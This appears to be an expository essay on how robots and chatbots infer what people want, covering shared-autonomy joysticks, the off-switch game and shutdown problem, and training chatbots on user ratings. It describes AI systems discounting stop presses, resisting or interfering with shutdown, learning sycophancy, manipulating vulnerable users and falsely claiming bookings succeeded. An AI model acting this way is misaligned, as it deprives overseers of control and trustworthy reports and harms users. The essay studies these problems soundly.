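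Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The +14 in the table has no effect on its choice. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

The speed knob has the same weakness. If the operator chose 7 while watching the robot cross an empty warehouse, the setting is good evidence of the speed they want in empty warehouses, but almost no evidence of the speed they want in the crowded corridor by the lifts. A robot that plans for the worst case would slow down by the lifts, where going too fast could hurt someone. If the operator had instead chosen 3 for the crowded corridor, the same robot would probably also crawl through the warehouse, in case the reason for the low setting applied there too. That would waste time, but it is less serious than hurting someone, and the operator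 can easily correct it.

### Joysticks

A joystick movement is both a specification and a clue. Pushing the joystick left commands a robot arm to move left, but it also suggests that the operator wants the cup on the left. The clue is useful because an arm may have seven joints and a joystick only two or three axes, so moving the arm precisely takes a lot of effort. In *shared autonomy*, the robot infers the goal from the joystick movements and helps with the motion.

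Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, describe a typical version. The robot keeps a list of possible goals, each with a weight for how probable it is, and updates the weights with Bayes' rule whenever the operator moves the joystick. The likelihood depends on the angle between the direction of the joystick and the direction in which the robot would move if it were helping with that goal:

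P(joystick input | goal) ∝ exp(β (cos(angle) + 1)).

Suppose the robot has two candidate targets, a cup and a box of tissues, that lie 60 degrees apart, and the operator pushes straight towards the cup. The cosine is 1 for the cup and 0.5 for the tissues, so with β = 1 each update multiplies the odds on the cup by e^0.5, or about 1.65. From even odds, three updates raise the cup's probability to 82%.

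After fifty updates the robot would be practically certain, although the operator may only have held the joystick still. If the operator changed their mind and pushed towards the tissues, the robot would need fifty more updates to get back to even odds. Fu and colleagues prevent this by capping each weight at 0.95, which cuts the fifty updates to six.

The robot then blends its own movement with the operator's:

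movement = α × robot's movement + (1 − α) × operator's movement.

In this formula α is the robot's share of control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that α should depend on the particular user and on the robot's confidence in itself and in that user. Fu and colleagues keep α at zero until one goal's weight passes 0.8, and then raise it only to 0.1. At 0.1, if the operator pushes left at 10 centimetres a second and the robot would go forward at the same speed, the arm moves left at 9 and forward at 1. When the operator pushes away from every goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and a language model uses that mismatch to suggest new goals.

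Twelve people did household tasks, such as opening a cabinet, with Fu and colleagues' system, two other assistants and an unassisted joystick. One of the other assistants, CASPER, settles on a single goal and then automates the whole task. It often chose the wrong goal, and people had to override it until it chose correctly. They complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Eleven of the twelve preferred Fu and colleagues' system, and the twelfth preferred no assistance. The systems differed in more than how early they committed to a goal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of committing too soon. Fu and colleagues' system was also no faster or more successful than the unassisted joystick, though people spent less time steering.

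The other assistant didn't have to guess the goal, because people told it aloud. They still said that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the twelve ranked it last. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people testing a navigation assistant similarly felt that the robot had a mind of its own, because it pushed them onto a shorter path than the one they wanted. An assistant can have the right destination and still ignore the route that the person is specifying with the joystick.

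When the inference works, it saves a good deal of effort. In *Assistron* (2026), people rearranged objects to match a picture the robot never saw. They had to use the joystick 41.7% of the time and their voice another 14.8%, and the robot worked by itself the rest of the time.

### Showing the operator the guess

The operator can't help the robot with its inference without knowing what it has inferred so far. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that has correctly inferred that its user wants the tissues. Its most efficient movement would also fit reaching for the cup, so the user can't tell that the robot has inferred the right goal, and keeps steering. The paper proposes that the robot choose movements that make the goal obvious as well as move toward it.

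Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tried the more direct method of telling the user what the robot had inferred. They had 25 people use a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The arm always inferred goals and blended movements in the same way, but the information people received varied. Some versions gave only the most likely goal, either as a box around the object on a screen or as a spoken name. Others also gave the probabilities of the alternatives, and one gave no information.

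With any of the four kinds of information, the robot inferred the assigned goal significantly more of the time and switched between goals less often. Because the inference was identical throughout, the improvement must have come from the way people moved the joystick. That fits the communicative reading, since people could choose their signals better once they knew what the robot had concluded.

The extra probabilities did not significantly improve matching or switching any further. For the simple shelving task, 52% of participants chose the on-screen version with probabilities as their favourite, but only 16% did for the more cluttered sorting task. Spoken probabilities were especially unpopular, and one participant was too distracted by them to concentrate. Only the single box on the screen raised trust significantly compared with no information, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56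 to 5.52 out of 7. The participants came from a university campus, and the results do not show how well the displays would work for people with motor impairments, who have the most to gain from such arms.

### When to take the number at face value

A setting should count as a specification when it controls a known quantity and the operator can see the effect. The speed knob in the warehouse meets both conditions. If 7 is too fast, the operator will notice and turn it down, so the robot would gain little by second-guessing the setting and would make the knob unpredictable. A calibrated style slider nearly meets them on the kind of text used to calibrate it. The case for treating the slider as a specification is weaker when nobody reads the output until much later, because nobody can correct a bad setting in the meantime.

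The case for inference is strongest when the robot reaches a situation the operator wasn't considering. An operator who set the speed to 7 in the warehouse hasn't chosen a speed for a wet ramp. The robot could slow to 4 there and display "slowed for wet floor", so that the operator doesn't think the knob is broken. If the operator then watches the robot on the ramp and overrides the reduction, they have chosen 7 for wet ramps as well, and the robot should treat 7 as a specification there too.

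Treating the knob setting as either a specification or a clue doesn't help the operator much if deliveries are late because the robot has to wait at doors. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes, of which the robot spends four moving and six waiting. If its speed is proportional to the setting, going from 5 to 7 saves only 1.1 minutes. The robot has the data to calculate this, and after the third increase in a week it should ask the operator whether deliveries are taking too long.

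## Whether a stop press should ever be discounted

A robot that slows to 4 on a wet ramp when its knob is set to 7 overrules its operator for the operator's own good. It could treat the stop button the same way. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway across the rug and 95% sure that its operator wants it to finish crossing when the operator presses stop. The press may be a slip, and halting will make the parcel late, so the robot seems to have a reason to keep going.

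Emergency-stop standards don't allow a machine to discount a stop press, but they were written for machines that can't interfere with their own stop buttons. A robot that plans ahead could disconnect the button or avoid people who might press it, so it matters whether the robot would have any reason of its own to leave the button working.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this as a game between a robot and an operator who both want what is best for the operator. The operator knows what the robot's planned action is worth to them, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

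- act at once, bypassing the button;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by announcing the action and giving the operator a chance to press stop.

If the robot defers and the operator presses, the result is worth 0. If the operator doesn't press, the robot goes ahead.

Suppose the action is worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. An operator who never errs would stop every bad action and allow every good one, so deferring to the operator is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

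Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with an operator like this, deferring is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. The robot can reason that the action must be good if the operator lets it continue, and that it is better off not acting if they press stop, because the action must then be bad. This gives the robot a reason to defer without being programmed to obey.

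Deferring to a stop press helps the robot only if the press depends on what the action is worth and the robot is unsure of that worth. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting for the lightning would be worth 1 point instead of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself. A robot that is certain of an action's value learns nothing from a press, so deferring to a perfect operator is no better than its best alternative, and deferring to one who sometimes errs is worse.

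### How often the operator may be wrong

Real operators do err. Say they make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting as long as *e* is below 40%. But the limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an unerring operator | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
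|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing are equally harmful, the robot defers to a stop press as long as it estimates that the operator makes fewer mistakes than it does.

Sometimes we would want a machine to discount a stop press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

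Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They show that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the operator decides correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting when

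P(bad) × loss × P(press | bad) > P(good) × gain × P(press | good).

The left side is what the robot saves when the operator rightly stops it, and the right side is what it loses when they stop it by mistake. If a bad action would cost 100 points instead of 10, a robot that is 95% confident should put up with an error rate of 34% instead of 5%. (If the loss is so large that acting is worth less than nothing on average, the robot has to compare deferring with switching itself off.)

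Dividing both sides by the overall probability of a press puts the condition in terms of the posterior from Bayes' rule. The condition is then that, after a press, the robot would expect the action to do more harm than good. So in this game a robot leaves its off switch alone only if the evidence from a press would be enough to make it stop anyway.

That protection is weaker than it sounds. In the rug example, a press raised the probability that something was wrong to 93%, partly because the operator's hand slipped on only 1% of uneventful crossings. If it slipped on 20% of them, the same press would leave a 60% chance that nothing was wrong, and with equal stakes the robot would keep going. The robot would therefore ignore a nervous operator who presses stop too often, even when the operator is right.

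An error rate that stays the same whatever the stakes may be too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential model instead, in which mistakes become rarer as more depends on the decision. An operator who fails to stop a slightly harmful action (−1 point) 38% of the time would fail to stop a seriously harmful one (−10) only 0.7% of the time. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

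σ² × *s* − |μ| × P(correction).

Here *s* is how strongly the operator's decision responds to the action's value, and a correction is when the operator overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the operator's competence. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Accidental presses don't follow this pattern, so the model probably overrates operators who make them.

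### Making the robot less sure

A designer might respond by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

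In practice, a machine is more likely to have too little doubt than too much, because much of machine learning produces a single best estimate with no measure of its reliability. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a simulated robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons and then chose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. Over 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while three versions that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did.

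Benavoli and colleagues also show that the result depends on how much asking burdens the operator. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, so any burden makes it stop deferring, even to a perfect operator. A robot that is 95% confident gains half a point by deferring to an unerring operator, so it would skip announcements that take up more than half a point of the operator's attention. A stop button that the operator can press at any time avoids most of this burden, since the robot doesn't have to ask before every move.

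### Listening without obeying

Both sides of the argument so far compare the robot's judgement with the operator's. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that the whole approach cannot achieve all that is claimed for it. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob does better to book without asking.

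The proof resembles a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that learning from a signal differs from deferring to it. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring to them is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. A robot can therefore value information about its operator's wishes and still go ahead after a clear "no".

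The theorem about information applies only to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is too slow to compute in complex problems, so a realistic robot would have reason to doubt its own updating.

Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior can sensibly ignore a "no". If Rob has good reason to think Alice wants the hotel, a "no" is probably a misunderstanding, and ignoring it serves her. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. Once signals can be misleading, a bad prior can be enough to make a robot ignore its off switch.

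Even if such a robot would still defer nearly all the time, Neth argues that a single failure could be irreversible, and borrows an example in which an AI carries out a plan against climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. The example is far-fetched, but irreversibility also matters for ordinary machines. A delivery robot that rolls over someone's hand can't undo the injury, though a mistaken hotel booking can usually be cancelled.

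### When the robot can see more

Suppose the operator has just pressed stop at a junction. The robot's camera shows a trolley speeding towards the junction, but the operator can't see round the corner. In the original game the operator knew everything relevant about the action, but here each side knows something the other doesn't.

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information may do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

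| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 point on average, and agree on version 2.0. This policy is worth 1 point overall. The pair gets 1.75 points if the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer that the code is modern whenever the robot waits.

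If the person knows everything the robot observes, the robot can always defer without loss. If the robot knows everything the person observes, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information makes the robot defer less, not more. In one, the person learns the full version number instead of its first digit. The best plan's value rises from 1 to 1.33, but that plan requires the robot to stop deferring on one of two types of code. Letting the robot send a short message can also reduce deference. With messages, the robot is sure to lose nothing by always deferring only if it can report everything it has seen.

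These plans may still be worrying, even though by definition they get the most value for the person. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model rarely include everything people care about, and people may care about keeping control. The plans also assume that the robot has the payoffs right and that the game lasts for one round. The robot at the junction may not even need to ignore the button, since it could sound an alarm and show the trolley on the operator's screen so that the operator can release the stop.

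### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the button is the robot's only source of information about what the operator wants. A real robot has others, such as records of past deliveries. Suppose the operator judges wrongly 10% of the time, while the robot would be wrong only 2% of the time after a long study of the records. With the original 60% chance that the action is good, deferring to the operator is worth 5 points and relying on the records 5.8. The robot would do better to disable the button, study the records and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it as a third condition on the result, beside the robot's uncertainty and the operator's competence.

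The online essay *updated deference* takes the objection further. A robot may accept being switched off because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it would usually prefer to learn this by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can pursue the goal later.

One possible solution would be to make the robot believe that it can never learn the goal from people's behaviour. But this would also remove its reason for deferring, which was that their behaviour was a guide to the goal. Another would be to give it doubts that no evidence could settle. The robot would then average over the remaining possibilities and act as if the average were its fixed goal.

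We wouldn't need the button if the robot always learned what people really want. The objection matters because a robot that starts with a wrong prior or a wrong model of people could learn everything available and still end up confidently mistaken. It would then be least inclined to defer when its operators most needed to stop it. The essay expects this of very capable systems that plan far ahead. A delivery robot is unlikely to resist a press today for the sake of next year's deliveries, but it would also grow more confident with experience, and the table above shows how confidence affects deference.

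### What obedience costs

The argument for letting a robot disobey is that doing so could add value. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that gets an order from a person at every step, uses the orders to infer what the person wants, and can either obey or do something else. They prove that if the robot's model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and strictly better overall if the person makes mistakes. All of the gain comes from disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when it was the best one available.

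People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the end, though their robot learns more slowly because their orders are noisier. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

The results were different when the simulated robot's model left out features the person cared about. The robot disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an operator's objection to noise would look like a senseless order to a robot whose model includes only rugs and speed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

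Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it infers the goal that best explains that order alone, then checks whether that goal would have led it to take the same action. If the robot's list of features is complete, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, the check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

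Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds even that too trusting for a shutdown command, because people need the button most when the robot's software is faulty. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it calculates that both possible outcomes are worth more than 1. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the gains from the other cases.

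Adding a stop button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond, because a faulty robot sees no reason to stop. If the designers hard-code it to stop when the button is pressed, the person can ask for the safe action and press stop if the robot starts on the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 point and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. The numbers are invented to make the loss large, but the reasoning holds for any error that the robot can't detect with its own model.

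The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether a robot's failure to defer is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey suggests. It takes demanding assumptions to prove that a robot inferring what a person wants will shut down when it should. *Human Control* (2023) assumes, among other things, that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed.

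### Obey first, infer afterwards

A designer can adopt Carey's hard-coded stop and still use the press as evidence. The robot always halts, and uses inference only to decide how to behave after its operator resets it. The nervous operator then gets a halt every time, but the robot doesn't conclude from each slip that it should avoid rugs.

In the off-switch game, always deferring to a stop press can score lower than acting without deferring. If the robot is 95% confident and the operator errs 10% of the time, always deferring is worth 8.5 points and acting is worth 9. But the game assumes that a mistaken stop loses the action's full value. An operator who stops a delivery robot by accident can reset it, and the parcel arrives a little late. If a mistaken stop loses 1 point instead of 10, always deferring is worth about 9.4 points, and it remains the better choice until the operator errs 34%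 of the time.

The halt has to last until the reset. A robot that stops for two seconds, infers that the press was a slip and drives on has discounted the press. The robot can use inference to choose its route and speed after the reset, but not to decide whether to resume.

The policy does worst where halting is dangerous, as at the junction with the trolley, or where the wrong person can reach the button. Designers can handle many such cases in advance, for example by making "stop" mean clearing the junction and then halting, or by putting the button out of the toddler's reach. They won't foresee everything, so some presses will cause harm that a more discerning robot would have avoided.

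Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators shouldn't always accept a refusal. So if a robot may refuse a stop, its operator needs another control to overrule the refusal, one the robot can't refuse. If the robot has only a stop button, it makes sense for that button to be the control it can't refuse.

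A hard-coded stop also works only if the operator can use it. Carey shows that if the faulty robot can avoid the place where people could stop it, the average loss of 2.5 points returns. A large reward for being off makes every robot switch itself off, including the working ones. Giving a robot exactly the reward it expected from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button increases its reward even a tiny bit.

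*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under standard assumptions about consistent preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a stop press to the one it expects with a press will prevent the press if it can, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore treats the stop instruction separately from the task, and requires that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that, in tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

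The delivery robot should therefore separate two lessons it could draw from the same halt. It may conclude that the operator probably dislikes something about the crossing, and go round the rug slowly next time. It should not also learn that it loses time whenever the operator is nearby, because it would then start choosing corridors where nobody could press the button. Orseau and Armstrong's corrected learning rules leave out this second kind of lesson.

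## What happens when systems are trained on users' ratings

A delivery robot may get a few button presses a week from one operator, while a popular chatbot gets ratings from millions of users. The hearts on Meta's chatbot carry an average of 0.011 bits per message, so a hundred million messages carry about 1.1 million bits, more than three times the 320,000 bits in Thinking Machines' mathematics run. A company with enough users can therefore make up for how little information each rating carries. Unlike a pass in the mathematics run, however, a heart shows only that a user wanted to leave one, not that the answer was correct.

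### Noise and bias

Some of the error in ratings is *noise*, which is random and cancels out as ratings accumulate. The rest is *bias*, which shifts ratings in the same direction every time. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 80% of them are good. If users rate 1.8% of answers regardless of their quality, the company gets 18,000 ratings, and about 80% are thumbs-up. The margin of error is 0.6 points either way, compared with 8 points for 100 ratings.

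Now suppose users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, because people are quicker to complain. The company still gets 18,000 ratings, but 8,000 are thumbs-up and 10,000 are thumbs-down, so the chatbot seems to be right 44% of the time. The margin of error is 0.7 points, but the true figure is 80%, which is 36 points higher. With ten times as many users, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be 36 points too low.

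In general, if *q* is the share of good answers, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the chances that a user rates a good or a bad one,

share of thumbs-up = *q r*₊ / (*q r*₊ + (1 − *q*) *r*₋).

The company can't work out the share of good answers from these two counts alone, because there are three unknowns. A chatbot with only 50% good answers would get the same 8,000 and 10,000 if its users rated 1.6% of the good answers and 2% of the bad ones. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the company can't infer both how good the answers were and how people decide when to rate from the ratings alone.

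In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated users who rated selectively, using a public collection of chatbot answers and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 points. Grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its real share of the traffic reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when the researchers also supplied rough figures for how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Without those figures, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points.

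Training mostly depends on which of two answers is better, so an error that affected all answers equally would do little harm. Errors are more harmful when people's rating habits vary with the kind of answer. Suppose users like 90% of a chatbot's clarifying questions but leave a heart on only one in a thousand of the ones they like, because the conversation is still going. They like 70% of its farewells and leave a heart on one in a hundred of those. Clarifying questions then get hearts 0.09% of the time and farewells 0.7%. A system that learns from hearts will treat farewells as nearly eight times better, although users like them less.

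### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on hearts and got a result much like this. They had chosen hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely linked to people coming back. When the share of hearts that new users gave on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. (People who like chatbots may do both, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay.)

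They first trained a small language model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share of hearted responses from the natural rate of 0.1% to 10%, because the natural rate would have given them only a thousand. To check the predictor, they used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with how the heart rate had changed when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, but they had not trained any of the ten versions to score well on the predictor.

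They then trained three versions, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score learned from paid annotators and 0.3 to a safety score.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
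| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations that the user hadn't finished, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart, because people often leave one when they end a pleasant conversation. The predictor was right about this correlation, but it was a mistake to assume that whatever correlates with a heart causes users to give one.

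The predictor also did poorly at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely leave a heart for a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only a little, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract them. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, and suggest that a later system could count hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness.

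### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a few months before Han and colleagues published, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that went wrong in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

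The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included more recent training data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how a moderate change can alter which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward.

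| Weights (primary, thumbs) | Flattering answer's total, compared with the candid one |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | +0.02 |

In the last row, the flattering answer scores only slightly higher, but training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely each time the choice comes up, so even a small difference can change how the model usually answers.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy, and the results of the tests it ran generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one, and the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs ratings, so if those ratings favour flattery, the test had the same bias as the training and its result was weaker evidence than it looked. Some expert testers had reported that the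 model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account lists further measures: tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for interested users, and a rule that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI still described thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

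This was an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction may also be a flawed signal. As Lambert recounts in lecture slides on training from human feedback, users later protested the loss of GPT-4o so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about a day, and they protested again when it retired the model in February 2026. Their long-term satisfaction doesn't show whether their attachment to the model was good for them.

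### The few who are easily influenced

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in simulation that training on ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had language models play the users and trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on those users' ratings. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

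Real users wouldn't all reward bad advice, so the researchers made most of the simulated users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others sound advice. To see why such a small group can matter, suppose each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they reward and −1 for the other kind.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% easily influenced users |
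|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | +0.96 |
| Encourages the 2% and advises the rest | +1.00 |

If the easily influenced share is *p*, giving everyone sound advice earns 1 − 2*p* and treating the two groups differently earns 1. Treating them differently therefore earns better ratings however small *p* is, provided the conversation reveals which kind of user is typing. The gain shrinks as *p* does. Training still found it when *p* was 2%, but would probably fail to at some smaller share.

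Behaviour like this is hard to detect from averages. The chatbot trained with 2% easily influenced users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather.

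Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The users' background descriptions also contained hints about who was gullible, although the exact wording of the hints didn't matter.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later examined more than 500,000 conversations that real users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed over personal judgments and decisions to the AI.

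Ratings were lower when users had seen the consequences. Conversations in which users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, for instance to an ex-partner, had far fewer thumbs-up than average. But where users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings were still above average, presumably because most of them never found out the belief was false. Users can therefore report a harm with a thumbs-down only if they notice it in time.

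Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's usual training would reward such answers. They used a standard *preference model*, which scores responses during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited this kind of dependence. This barely changed the share of harmful answers, so the preference model doesn't share the bias of the raw thumbs ratings, but it doesn't correct for it either. Because the study compares different people's conversations, it can't show that the harmful content caused the better ratings. The researchers also didn't look for a chatbot that singles out vulnerable users.

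### How Meta and others use ratings now

One of the most detailed recent accounts comes from another team at Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They too trained models to predict users' reactions, but decided that these were unsuitable as a direct reward, for reasons that match the examples above:

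- Users skip the thumbs on early clarifying questions and rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- They often rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The balance of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image-making, so the predictor can do well by recognising the use instead of judging the response.
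- A user's mood from earlier in the conversation affects how they rate the latest message.

At Meta, trained annotators who compare responses now supply the main reward for these chatbots. Predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will keep talking only help to rank several candidate responses, the best of which becomes a training example. This limits the damage a biased prediction can do, because it is one of several scores and is used to choose among responses the models already give.

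Annotators' judgments can also mislead training. The reward model trained on them scored the twelfth version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high figure, but in the live test a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbots fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public raised engagement, but engagement, like hearts, is only a stand-in for what users want.

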